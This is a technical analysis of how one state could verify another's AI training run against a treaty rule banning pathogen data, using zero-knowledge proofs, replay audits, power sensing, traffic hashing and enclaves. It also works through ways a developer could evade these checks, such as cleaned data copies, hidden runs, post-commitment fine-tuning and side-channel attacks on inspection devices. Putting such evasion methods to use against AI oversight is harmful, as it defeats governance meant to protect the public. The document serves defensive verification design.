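In earlier work from 2023, Garg and colleagues proved complete training runs of logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per input feature. Their training dataset is the largest in any of these systems. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, it was 4 gigabytes, and they compressed it with polynomial commitments and produced a proof less than 10% as long as the data. Proving took about 4,000 times as much work as training.

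The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a useful addition to the last step of the procedure. In a system called ZkAudit, the developer commits to its data and weights, proves the training, and later proves the value of any function the auditors choose. B could use this to check the pathogen rule and the training against the same commitment to D.

### What newer systems prove

In *ZKPROV*, Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) try to show that an answer comes from a language model trained on an authorised dataset, without proving the training steps. An authority builds a hash tree over the dataset and signs the root. The developer fine-tunes a model and commits to the change ΔW in each layer's weights. For each layer, the developer also derives a vector v by hashing and commits to the inner product of ΔW and v. The developer then proves that the signature is valid, that the inner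 products are correct, and that ΔW is the difference between the old and new weights.

None of these checks connects ΔW with the data. Suppose v = (3, 10) and training on the authorised dataset would give ΔW = (4, 1), whose inner product with v is 22. A trains on other data instead, gets ΔW = (6, 2), and commits to 38. Every check passes, because 38 is the correct inner product for the weights A committed to.

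The soundness theorem of Namazi and colleagues counts a proof as a forgery only if it contains a signature on a dataset description that the authority never signed. A signed description of D paired with a model trained on something else is therefore not a forgery. So the theorem doesn't establish their claim that the system offers statistical guarantees that the model couldn't have reached its state without exposure to the claimed data. State B would learn only that A has a signed dataset and a fine-tuned model, which B probably already knew.

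The proofs are fast because they leave out the training. Namazi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 800 medical questions and report proving times of 0.84 seconds for 8 layers and 1.45 seconds for 32, but their comparison with other systems lists 122 seconds. The proof depends on KZG commitments, BLS signatures, a collision-resistant hash function and the recursive proof system HyperNova.

ZKBoost does prove complete training, but for decision trees instead of neural networks. XGBoost, a popular program for learning from tables of data, builds its trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The finished trees are already part of A's claim, so Melissaris and colleagues don't rebuild them. Their circuit sends every record through each tree, adds up the gradients from the leaves to the root, and confirms that every split was the best available. It can check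 the trees in parallel.

Proving 100 trees on a dataset with about 40,000 records and 54 features took 53 minutes on a fast local network. The two sides exchanged 154 gigabytes, thousands of times the size of the data. The running time grew in proportion to the number of trees but only slightly with the number of records. Fixed-point training came within 1% of the accuracy of ordinary XGBoost.

ZKBoost uses an unusual kind of commitment. B has a secret number Δ and, for each value x that A commits to, another secret number k. A holds x and the tag k + Δx. For example, if Δ = 5 and k = 11, the tag for 7 is 46 modulo 97. To claim later that the value was 8, A would need the tag 51, which it can find only by guessing Δ.

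B needs a separate k for every value, so these commitments aren't short and the counting argument against short commitments doesn't apply. They would bind even an A with unlimited computing power if a trusted party handed out the secret numbers. In practice, A and B generate those numbers with a protocol for vector oblivious linear evaluation (VOLE), and the efficient VOLE protocols depend on computational assumptions. Melissaris and colleagues prove security assuming that the VOLE step works perfectly.

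In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a finished model, and the auditor then picks some text. The developer proves how well the committed model predicts that text, or how it scores on another measure that the auditor fixed beforehand. The proof covers one forward pass through the network, with no gradients or weight updates, so despite its name, zkLLMPoT doesn't prove a training run. Liang and colleagues state this limit and consider proofs of full training impractical for language models with current techniques.

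B could still commission such an evaluation on known pathogen protocols without seeing the weights, because a model that predicts a document unusually well may have memorised it. Poor predictions of the protocols wouldn't prove that A hadn't trained on them, because a model can learn from a document without memorising it, and A could train the model to hide what it knows. The proof also applies to a copy of the weights rounded to integers, which isn't exactly the model A uses.

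For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds on one A100 GPU. Committing to the weights first takes another 138 to 206 seconds. Each proof is 17 to 20 mebibytes, and B can check it in less than half a second. For 13 billion weights, proving takes 131 seconds. These figures are sums of separately measured operations on synthetic numbers, partly interpolated, not timings of a complete proof.

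Like zkDL, zkLLMPoT uses Pedersen commitments in the Hyrax arrangement, here on the curve BLS12-381. Its sum-checks and table lookups have a combined soundness error below 2⁻²⁰⁹, while Liang and colleagues put the error of the whole protocol at about 2⁻¹²⁷. Almost all of the protocol's error comes from the assumptions behind the commitment, which a large quantum computer would break.

| System | What A proves | Largest case reported | Prover's time | Commitment |
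|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Complete training of a logistic regression | 4 GB of data | 10 minutes, plus an hour to commit | Polynomial commitments to the data |
| zkDL | Training steps of a neural network | 10 million weights, batch of 64 | Under 1 second per step | Pedersen, Hyrax arrangement |
| Kaizen | All training steps so far | 10 million weights, batch of 16 | 882 seconds per step | Polynomial commitment with merged openings |
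| ZKPROV | A signed dataset and correct inner products | Llama-3.1-8B, 800 samples | 0.8 to 1.5 seconds | KZG |
| ZKBoost | Complete training of 100 trees | About 40,000 records | 53 minutes | VOLE-based tags |
| zkLLMPoT | One evaluation of a finished model | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds | Pedersen, Hyrax arrangement |

### How far away a petabyte is

A petabyte of text holds about 200 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a run of 10²⁷ operations on this text would train a model with about 800 billion weights. The dataset is 250,000 times as large as the one Garg and colleagues used, and the model is 80,000 times as large as those in Kaizen and zkDL.

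Data size alone isn't the main obstacle. Liang and colleagues' comparison of systems lists 3,690 seconds of commitment and 600 seconds of proving for Garg and colleagues' logistic regression. That model has only about a thousand weights, so nearly all of the commitment time must be spent on the data. If both figures grew in proportion to the data, one machine would need 29 years to commit to a petabyte and almost five years to prove training on it. A thousand machines could do both in under two weeks, and the proof would be about 90 terabytes.

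Large models need far more arithmetic per byte. The next table converts the published times into operations proved per second and extrapolates to 10²⁷ operations. It assumes that Kaizen's VGG-11 needs about 150 million multiplications per image and that zkDL's network uses each weight once per image.

| System | Operations proved per second | Time for 10²⁷ operations on one machine |
|---|---|---|
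| Kaizen | 17 million | 1.9 trillion years |
| zkDL | 3.8 billion | 8 billion years |
| zkLLMPoT (forward pass only) | 100 billion | 310 million years |

The training would take about 250,000 A100-years if each GPU performed 125 trillion operations a second, so proving it at zkLLMPoT's rate would take more than a thousand times as much computation as the training.

That ratio could fall with larger models and batches, which need less proving work per operation. In a sum-check for a matrix product, the prover's work grows with the size of the matrices instead of the number of multiplications. Liang and colleagues' proving time grew 8.3-fold when the number of weights grew 104-fold. If this trend continued to 800 billion weights, the estimate would drop to about 33 million years. But zkLLMPoT has no circuits for gradients or weight updates, and the extrapolation assumes proving them would be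 as efficient as proving the forward pass.

Computing the commitments takes additional time. Liang and colleagues needed about 133 seconds per billion weights. The table applies that rate to everything A would have to commit to, assuming a million training steps and 100 million intermediate values and hints per token.

| What A commits to | Number of values | Time on one A100 |
|---|---|---|
| D, one token per value | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 10 months |
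| The weights after every step | 8 × 10¹⁷ | 3,400 years |
| Intermediate values and hints | 2 × 10²² | 84 million years |

Committing to D is one part in 100 million of the total. The hash-based commitment described earlier takes about 130 nanoseconds per value on a single processor core, so one core would replace each GPU. At five cents per core-hour, committing to the intermediate values would still cost about $35 billion, compared with $250 for the petabyte.

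A could commit to D now and prove simple facts about it soon afterwards. Proving that a large language model came from training on D would require at least a thousandfold improvement and a way to avoid committing to most of the intermediate values.

### What B would gain by reading the data

If A lets B's device read D, the device can keep a secret fingerprint of D, so A no longer needs to commit to D. Even then, none of the systems above would become a proof with statistical soundness, because each also uses commitments or signatures for other things.

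Reading D would not help B in ZKPROV, because the protocol contains no claim relating the data to the weights. In zkLLMPoT, B already reads the evaluation text and checks it directly, but sees only commitments to the weights and intermediate values. A device that could read ZKBoost's small datasets could train the trees itself. In zkDL and Kaizen, having B read D would remove the assumption about D, but the assumptions about everything the training computes from D would remain.

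| Remaining computational part | Why A uses it | How B could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the final weights | A wants to hide them | The device reads them and keeps a fingerprint |
| Commitments to the weights between steps | A proves the steps separately | GKR runs through the whole training circuit |
| Commitments to hints and intermediate values | Field arithmetic has no signs or rounding | The circuit computes every bit itself |
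| Joined proofs | B wants a single short proof | B checks every step |
| Challenges from a hash function | B isn't present | B sends live challenges |

The final weights are the easiest to deal with, because a device could read four terabytes of them in seven minutes at ten gigabytes per second.

The hints are much harder to handle, because B's device can't read them all. Reading 2 × 10²² values of eight bytes each would take 500,000 years at ten gigabytes per second. A circuit made of logic gates needs no hints, since it works on individual bits from start to finish, and it can reproduce the chips' floating-point rounding exactly. But one multiplication takes perhaps a thousand gates arranged in about 30 layers. The training circuit would have 10³⁰ gates, and the live questioning estimated for GKR would grow from two weeks to more than a year.

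Cutting the run into a thousand stretches, as described earlier, would shorten the questioning to about ten hours but wouldn't reduce A's workload. At ten field operations per gate and a trillion operations a second, A would need about 300 billion GPU-years. A statistically sound proof of a large training run is therefore possible in principle if the device may read the data and the weights, but producing one would take more computation than anyone could supply.

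B could also get statistical soundness without seeing D unencrypted. Das and colleagues, following Goldwasser and colleagues, describe a version of their protocol in which part of the input stays hidden. This version is sound against a prover with unlimited computing power and needs only a one-way function to keep the hidden part secret. Its messages are at least about as long as the hidden input, so it doesn't contradict the limit on short commitments. For the petabyte, A would in effect send B an encrypted copy of D and then prove statements about it.

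The messages also get longer as the circuit gets deeper, so the method would suit a check of the pathogen rule better than a proof of training. With this method, B would no longer have to worry that A can break a commitment, but A would have to trust that B can't decrypt the petabyte, now or in the decades after the treaty ends.

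## Tying the digest to the training run that took place

Even a flawless proof about the data behind a digest doesn't show that A's chips trained on that data. A can cheat without breaking any cryptography, most easily by deleting 200,000 forbidden documents from a copy of D, committing to the copy and training on the original.

A can also hide an entire run by training a larger model on other chips without telling B, while it trains a small model on D and proves every step of that training.

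If B watches the main run too closely for either of these, A can train on D as promised, commit to the final weights, and then train the model a little more on the forbidden documents. These documents contain about a gigabyte of text, or 200 million tokens. For a model with 800 billion weights, one pass over them takes about 10²¹ operations, a millionth of the computation in the original run. A thousand A100s could finish it in a little over two hours.

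The agreement also has to specify when A commits. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examines earlier schemes for certifying a hidden model. Most of them either don't state when the prover sees the test data or assume that the prover's training data or model is honest. A prover that sees the test data before committing can forge training data to suit it.

### Logging the run as it happens

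It is harder for A to invent a long series of records than a single digest. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a proof-of-concept platform that records hashes during training and signs them. The signature shows that nobody has changed the files since, but B has to trust whoever runs the platform. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) separates whether the stored records are intact from whether the developer did the computation honestly, and hashes can establish only the first.

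*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses both. At every step, its system records a hash of the batch and a short sketch of the weights before and after the update. The sketch after one step must match the sketch before the next, and the system replays a random selection of steps. For a model with two billion weights, this slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. To keep the system fast, Liu and Sharma rely on an obfuscated program on the trainer's own machines, and they assume that the trainer can't forge, extract or alter it. That may be good enough for the research leaderboard they have set up, but a state could have a team of engineers spend years trying to break the program.

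B doesn't need such a program if A sends its records live. 32-byte digests for a million steps total only 32 megabytes. While the real training is going on, A would then have to produce records that can pass a replay. To train on forbidden data, it would also have to carry out the declared run on other chips, and so hide a data centre as well as the dataset.

### Re-running part of the log

To replay a step, B needs the batch and the complete training state before it, including the optimizer's running averages and the state of the random number generator. B repeats the step and compares the result with the log. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Where exact replay isn't possible, B has to tolerate small differences. *OVIG* (2026), for example, flags only deviations above a calibrated boundary, so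 A can make small changes below it without being detected.

Replay takes so much compute that B can only replay a sample of the steps. Xia and colleagues calculate that replaying 10 steps out of 200 finds a single false step 5% of the time, and at least one of ten false steps 41% of the time. In a run that spreads a petabyte over a million steps, each batch holds a gigabyte, so all 200,000 forbidden documents fit into one batch. Replaying 1% of the steps would take about 2,500 A100-years and would have a 1% chance of catching that batch. The model would learn more if A spread the documents over many steps, but B's chance of catching at least one of those steps would then rise to 63% for 100 steps and 95% for 300.

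Focusing an audit on suspicious steps helps catch only some kinds of cheating. Xia and colleagues ranked steps by the reported changes in the loss and the weights, then sampled more heavily from the top. Compared with uniform sampling, this cut the median audit time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of altered learning rate, but made the audit 38% longer for skipped updates, which didn't stand out. Because A writes the reports, it can also smooth the reported changes so that altered steps rank lower.

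Baker and colleagues describe a harder case called "glue-ing", in which the prover presents pieces of different runs as one. Only the steps where the pieces join are false, so a random sample will usually miss them. B therefore needs a test that takes little compute and can be run on every step, such as a check for sudden jumps in the weights. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) add a test based on their finding that models briefly memorise the data they have just trained on. If a checkpoint shows no trace of its supposed batch, the log is probably false. But a model can memorise both the declared batch and some undeclared text, and Liu and Sharma point out that such tests rarely detect additions. Choi and colleagues also expect a verifier to miss changes to a few data points.

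Replay also requires A to put its data and weights where B's checks can reach them. Baker and colleagues suggest a small cluster that B supplies and operates inside a room that A guards, with A controlling every wire and screening the staff as they leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes that each side repeat the computation on machines it trusts and that the two sides compare the results under controlled conditions. The working paper keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback if they mature.

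### Finding runs that A didn't declare

B can't replay a run that A never logged. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which A registers what all its chips did, B checks the register, and the chip-hours left unaccounted for must be too few for a violation. Assuming an error of 5%, A could hide another 5 × 10²⁵ operations on a cluster that performed 10²⁷ declared ones, which is 50,000 times as many as A needs to train on the forbidden documents after the commitment.

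Electrical measurements can detect shorter runs. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the supply of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A detector that had learned only from permitted work (inference and idling) flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows containing training. When run continuously, it detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

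The model in that experiment had only 168 million weights, and Kimpson didn't test an operator who adapts to the detector. A could also corrupt the recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one type of hidden training completely and gave no false alarms that might have warned B. Even a perfect detector of this kind would show only that a chip was training, not what data it was training on, because the current should look much the same whether or not a batch contains a forbidden document.

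B could also make undeclared training harder instead of trying to detect it. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips so that they can answer queries but can't efficiently train a large model together. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits separated training from inference. It also mentions a 2026 prototype from the engineering firm Amodo that limits the bandwidth of individual server trays.

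### Recording what enters the cluster

The training data has to reach the chips, so B can record what comes in. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway that hashes all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. B receives only the hashes, and A keeps the traffic. B can later pick hashes at random, and A must then supply the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If A has misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. If A has misreported one in a million, the chance is 0.3%.

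For training data, B can do better than sampling. If the gateway hashes the incoming data in one-megabyte pieces, those hashes are the leaves of D's hash tree, and B can compute the root from them. B then gets the digest from the data that entered the cluster rather than from A, so A can no longer deceive B by committing to a cleaned copy.

A could still hide a gigabyte of forbidden text in a petabyte of video by changing about one bit in a million. Cankaya and colleagues don't try to prevent hidden messages in incoming data, but A would need undeclared code to extract the text, and replaying the affected steps could expose that code. The forbidden data might also be inside the cluster already. Baker and colleagues suggest checking for this by filling the cluster's memory with data and testing whether the cluster can return it. If the data is random, A can't return it without storing it,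 however much computing power A has. This check doesn't cover a drive that A has unplugged. A model inside the cluster could also generate new training data, which would never pass through the gateway.

The gateway exists only as a design. Its inventors designed it for serving customers, not training, and their software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, while a petabyte spread over a 100-day training run needs about 930 megabits a second. They also estimate that a fully loaded cluster of 200,000 GPUs could, in the worst case, hide 40 megabits of data a second in its answers to customers, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days.

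### Trusting the hardware

A's own chips could produce the digest. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains how this works with an enclave, a protected part of a processor. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The chip hashes the enclave's software as it loads and signs the result, and the manufacturer's certificates show that the key belongs to a genuine chip. B therefore has to trust the manufacturer, the chip's design and the signature scheme, while A holds the chip. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in technologies of this kind from Intel and AMD. Valsorda's doubts about 256-bit elliptic curves also apply to enclaves that sign with them.

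In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider separate security processors in sealed cases. Two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each bloc could also build its own enclosure, one inside the other. Inspectors would take apart a random sample of finished devices. Sampling one in 1,000 would give them a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. Aarne and Petrie warn that formal proofs of correctness are much less suited to physical defences than to software.

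Cankaya and colleagues avoid jointly trusted processors. An optical splitter, a passive component that both sides can inspect, gives A a copy of everything the gateway sends to B. A recomputes the hashes on its own machines and confirms that the traffic contains nothing else. If one side's processor misbehaves, the other side can see it. This works because a hash has only one correct value and involves no secrets.

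Engineers have tested pieces of these systems but not a complete one. Lawfare describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic of code that the parties could inspect together. According to Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, the builders have mostly agreed on a first version, with add-on devices in the data centre and a checking cluster that can release only a little information. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a non-expert's overview from 1 December, concludes that the tools aren't ready. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise says physical inspections could be deployed now, but they are labour-intensive and can't monitor a site continuously.

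### A device with a secret point

Suppose B owns the device on the incoming data line, and the device computes a secret fingerprint instead of a hash. One or two processor cores from 2011 could keep up with the 100-day run, whose data arrives at 116 megabytes a second. A's proof that the data meets the rule would have a statistical guarantee as long as three physical conditions hold: the device reads the same data that the chips receive, A does not learn the fingerprint's random point before the session ends, and nobody alters the result.

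For the pathogen rule, B wouldn't need a proof of training. If everything that could reach the chips passed through the device, and none of it broke the rule, A can't have trained on forbidden documents from outside using those chips. The initial weights count as one of these inputs, so they must either come from the public seed or have a history that B has checked. A rule that requires A to train on certain data would still need replay or a proof, because A could send the data in and ignore it.

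A hashing device must read the real data, just as a device that computes the fingerprint at a secret point must, so B relies on custody and inspection either way. The advantage of the fingerprint is that B doesn't also have to assume that A can't find collisions. To attack the device, A has to succeed in a particular building before the session ends, and may leave marks on a seal. If A had a secret method for finding collisions, A could use it elsewhere, without that deadline or the risk of leaving marks.

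A hashing device holds no secret, so A can open an identical one, read its memory and measure it while it runs without learning anything that helps it cheat. But the fingerprint device has to keep a secret for months in a building that A controls, while it multiplies about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ items, all of which A knows, by weights derived from that secret. These are ideal conditions for power analysis, a technique from the 1990s that extracts keys from small variations in a chip's electricity use, often with only thousands of measurements. A could clamp a probe like Kimpson's to B's device. A battery, shielding and randomised arithmetic would make the attack harder, but B couldn't prove that they had stopped it.

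This device is also riskier for A, because A can't check a fingerprint before releasing it, as it can with a hash. Cankaya and colleagues think that trying to block every bit of hidden communication is probably futile. A could filter the device's power supply, cut its other connections and delay its output, but might still refuse to let a sealed box holding a secret read classified data.

A device that releases only a verdict would leak much less, since "pass" or "fail" is a single bit, but it would need more computing power. Running a classifier with a billion weights over 200 trillion tokens in 100 days takes about 370 A100s. Proving the same computation at zkLLMPoT's best rate would take over a thousand times as many. If A is willing to let B operate a sealed cluster that reads D, B should run the classifier there and skip the proof.

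### The weakest link

| Design | Likely weakest link | Benefit of removing the hash assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A supplies the digest | A cleaned copy of the data | None |
| Live log with partial replay | A few false steps, or a run outside the log | Very small |
| Power sensors and chip counts | Small runs, or corrupted reference recordings | None |
| Hashes of incoming traffic | Data that arrives by another route or is already inside | Small until B closes those routes |
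| Enclaves in A's chips | Hardware flaws and the manufacturer's keys | Very small |
| B's device with a secret point | Other routes for data, or a leak of the point | Already included |

Switching from a hash to a fingerprint might matter little. Suppose A has a 5% chance of getting data past the device and a 0.1% chance of having a secret collision attack. B's total risk is then about 5.1% with a hashing device and 5% with a fingerprinting device whose point is perfectly safe. But if A has a 2% chance of stealing the point, the risk with the fingerprinting device rises to about 6.9%, making it the worse choice despite its unconditional proof.

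The balance changes if inspectors can reduce the risk from other routes to a fraction of a percent, or if the alternative is a newer assumption such as the one behind KZG. It also changes if B suspects A is years ahead in cryptanalysis, which is easier to imagine after the discoveries of late 2026.

B's device can also compute both the secret fingerprint and the root of the hash tree in the same pass. B would then ask for two separate proofs that the data meets the rule, one checked against each value. To pass both checks with a false claim about the data the device read, A would have to learn the point and also break the hash function. With the probabilities above, the chance of that is one in 50,000, but A's 5% chance of getting data past the device stays the same.
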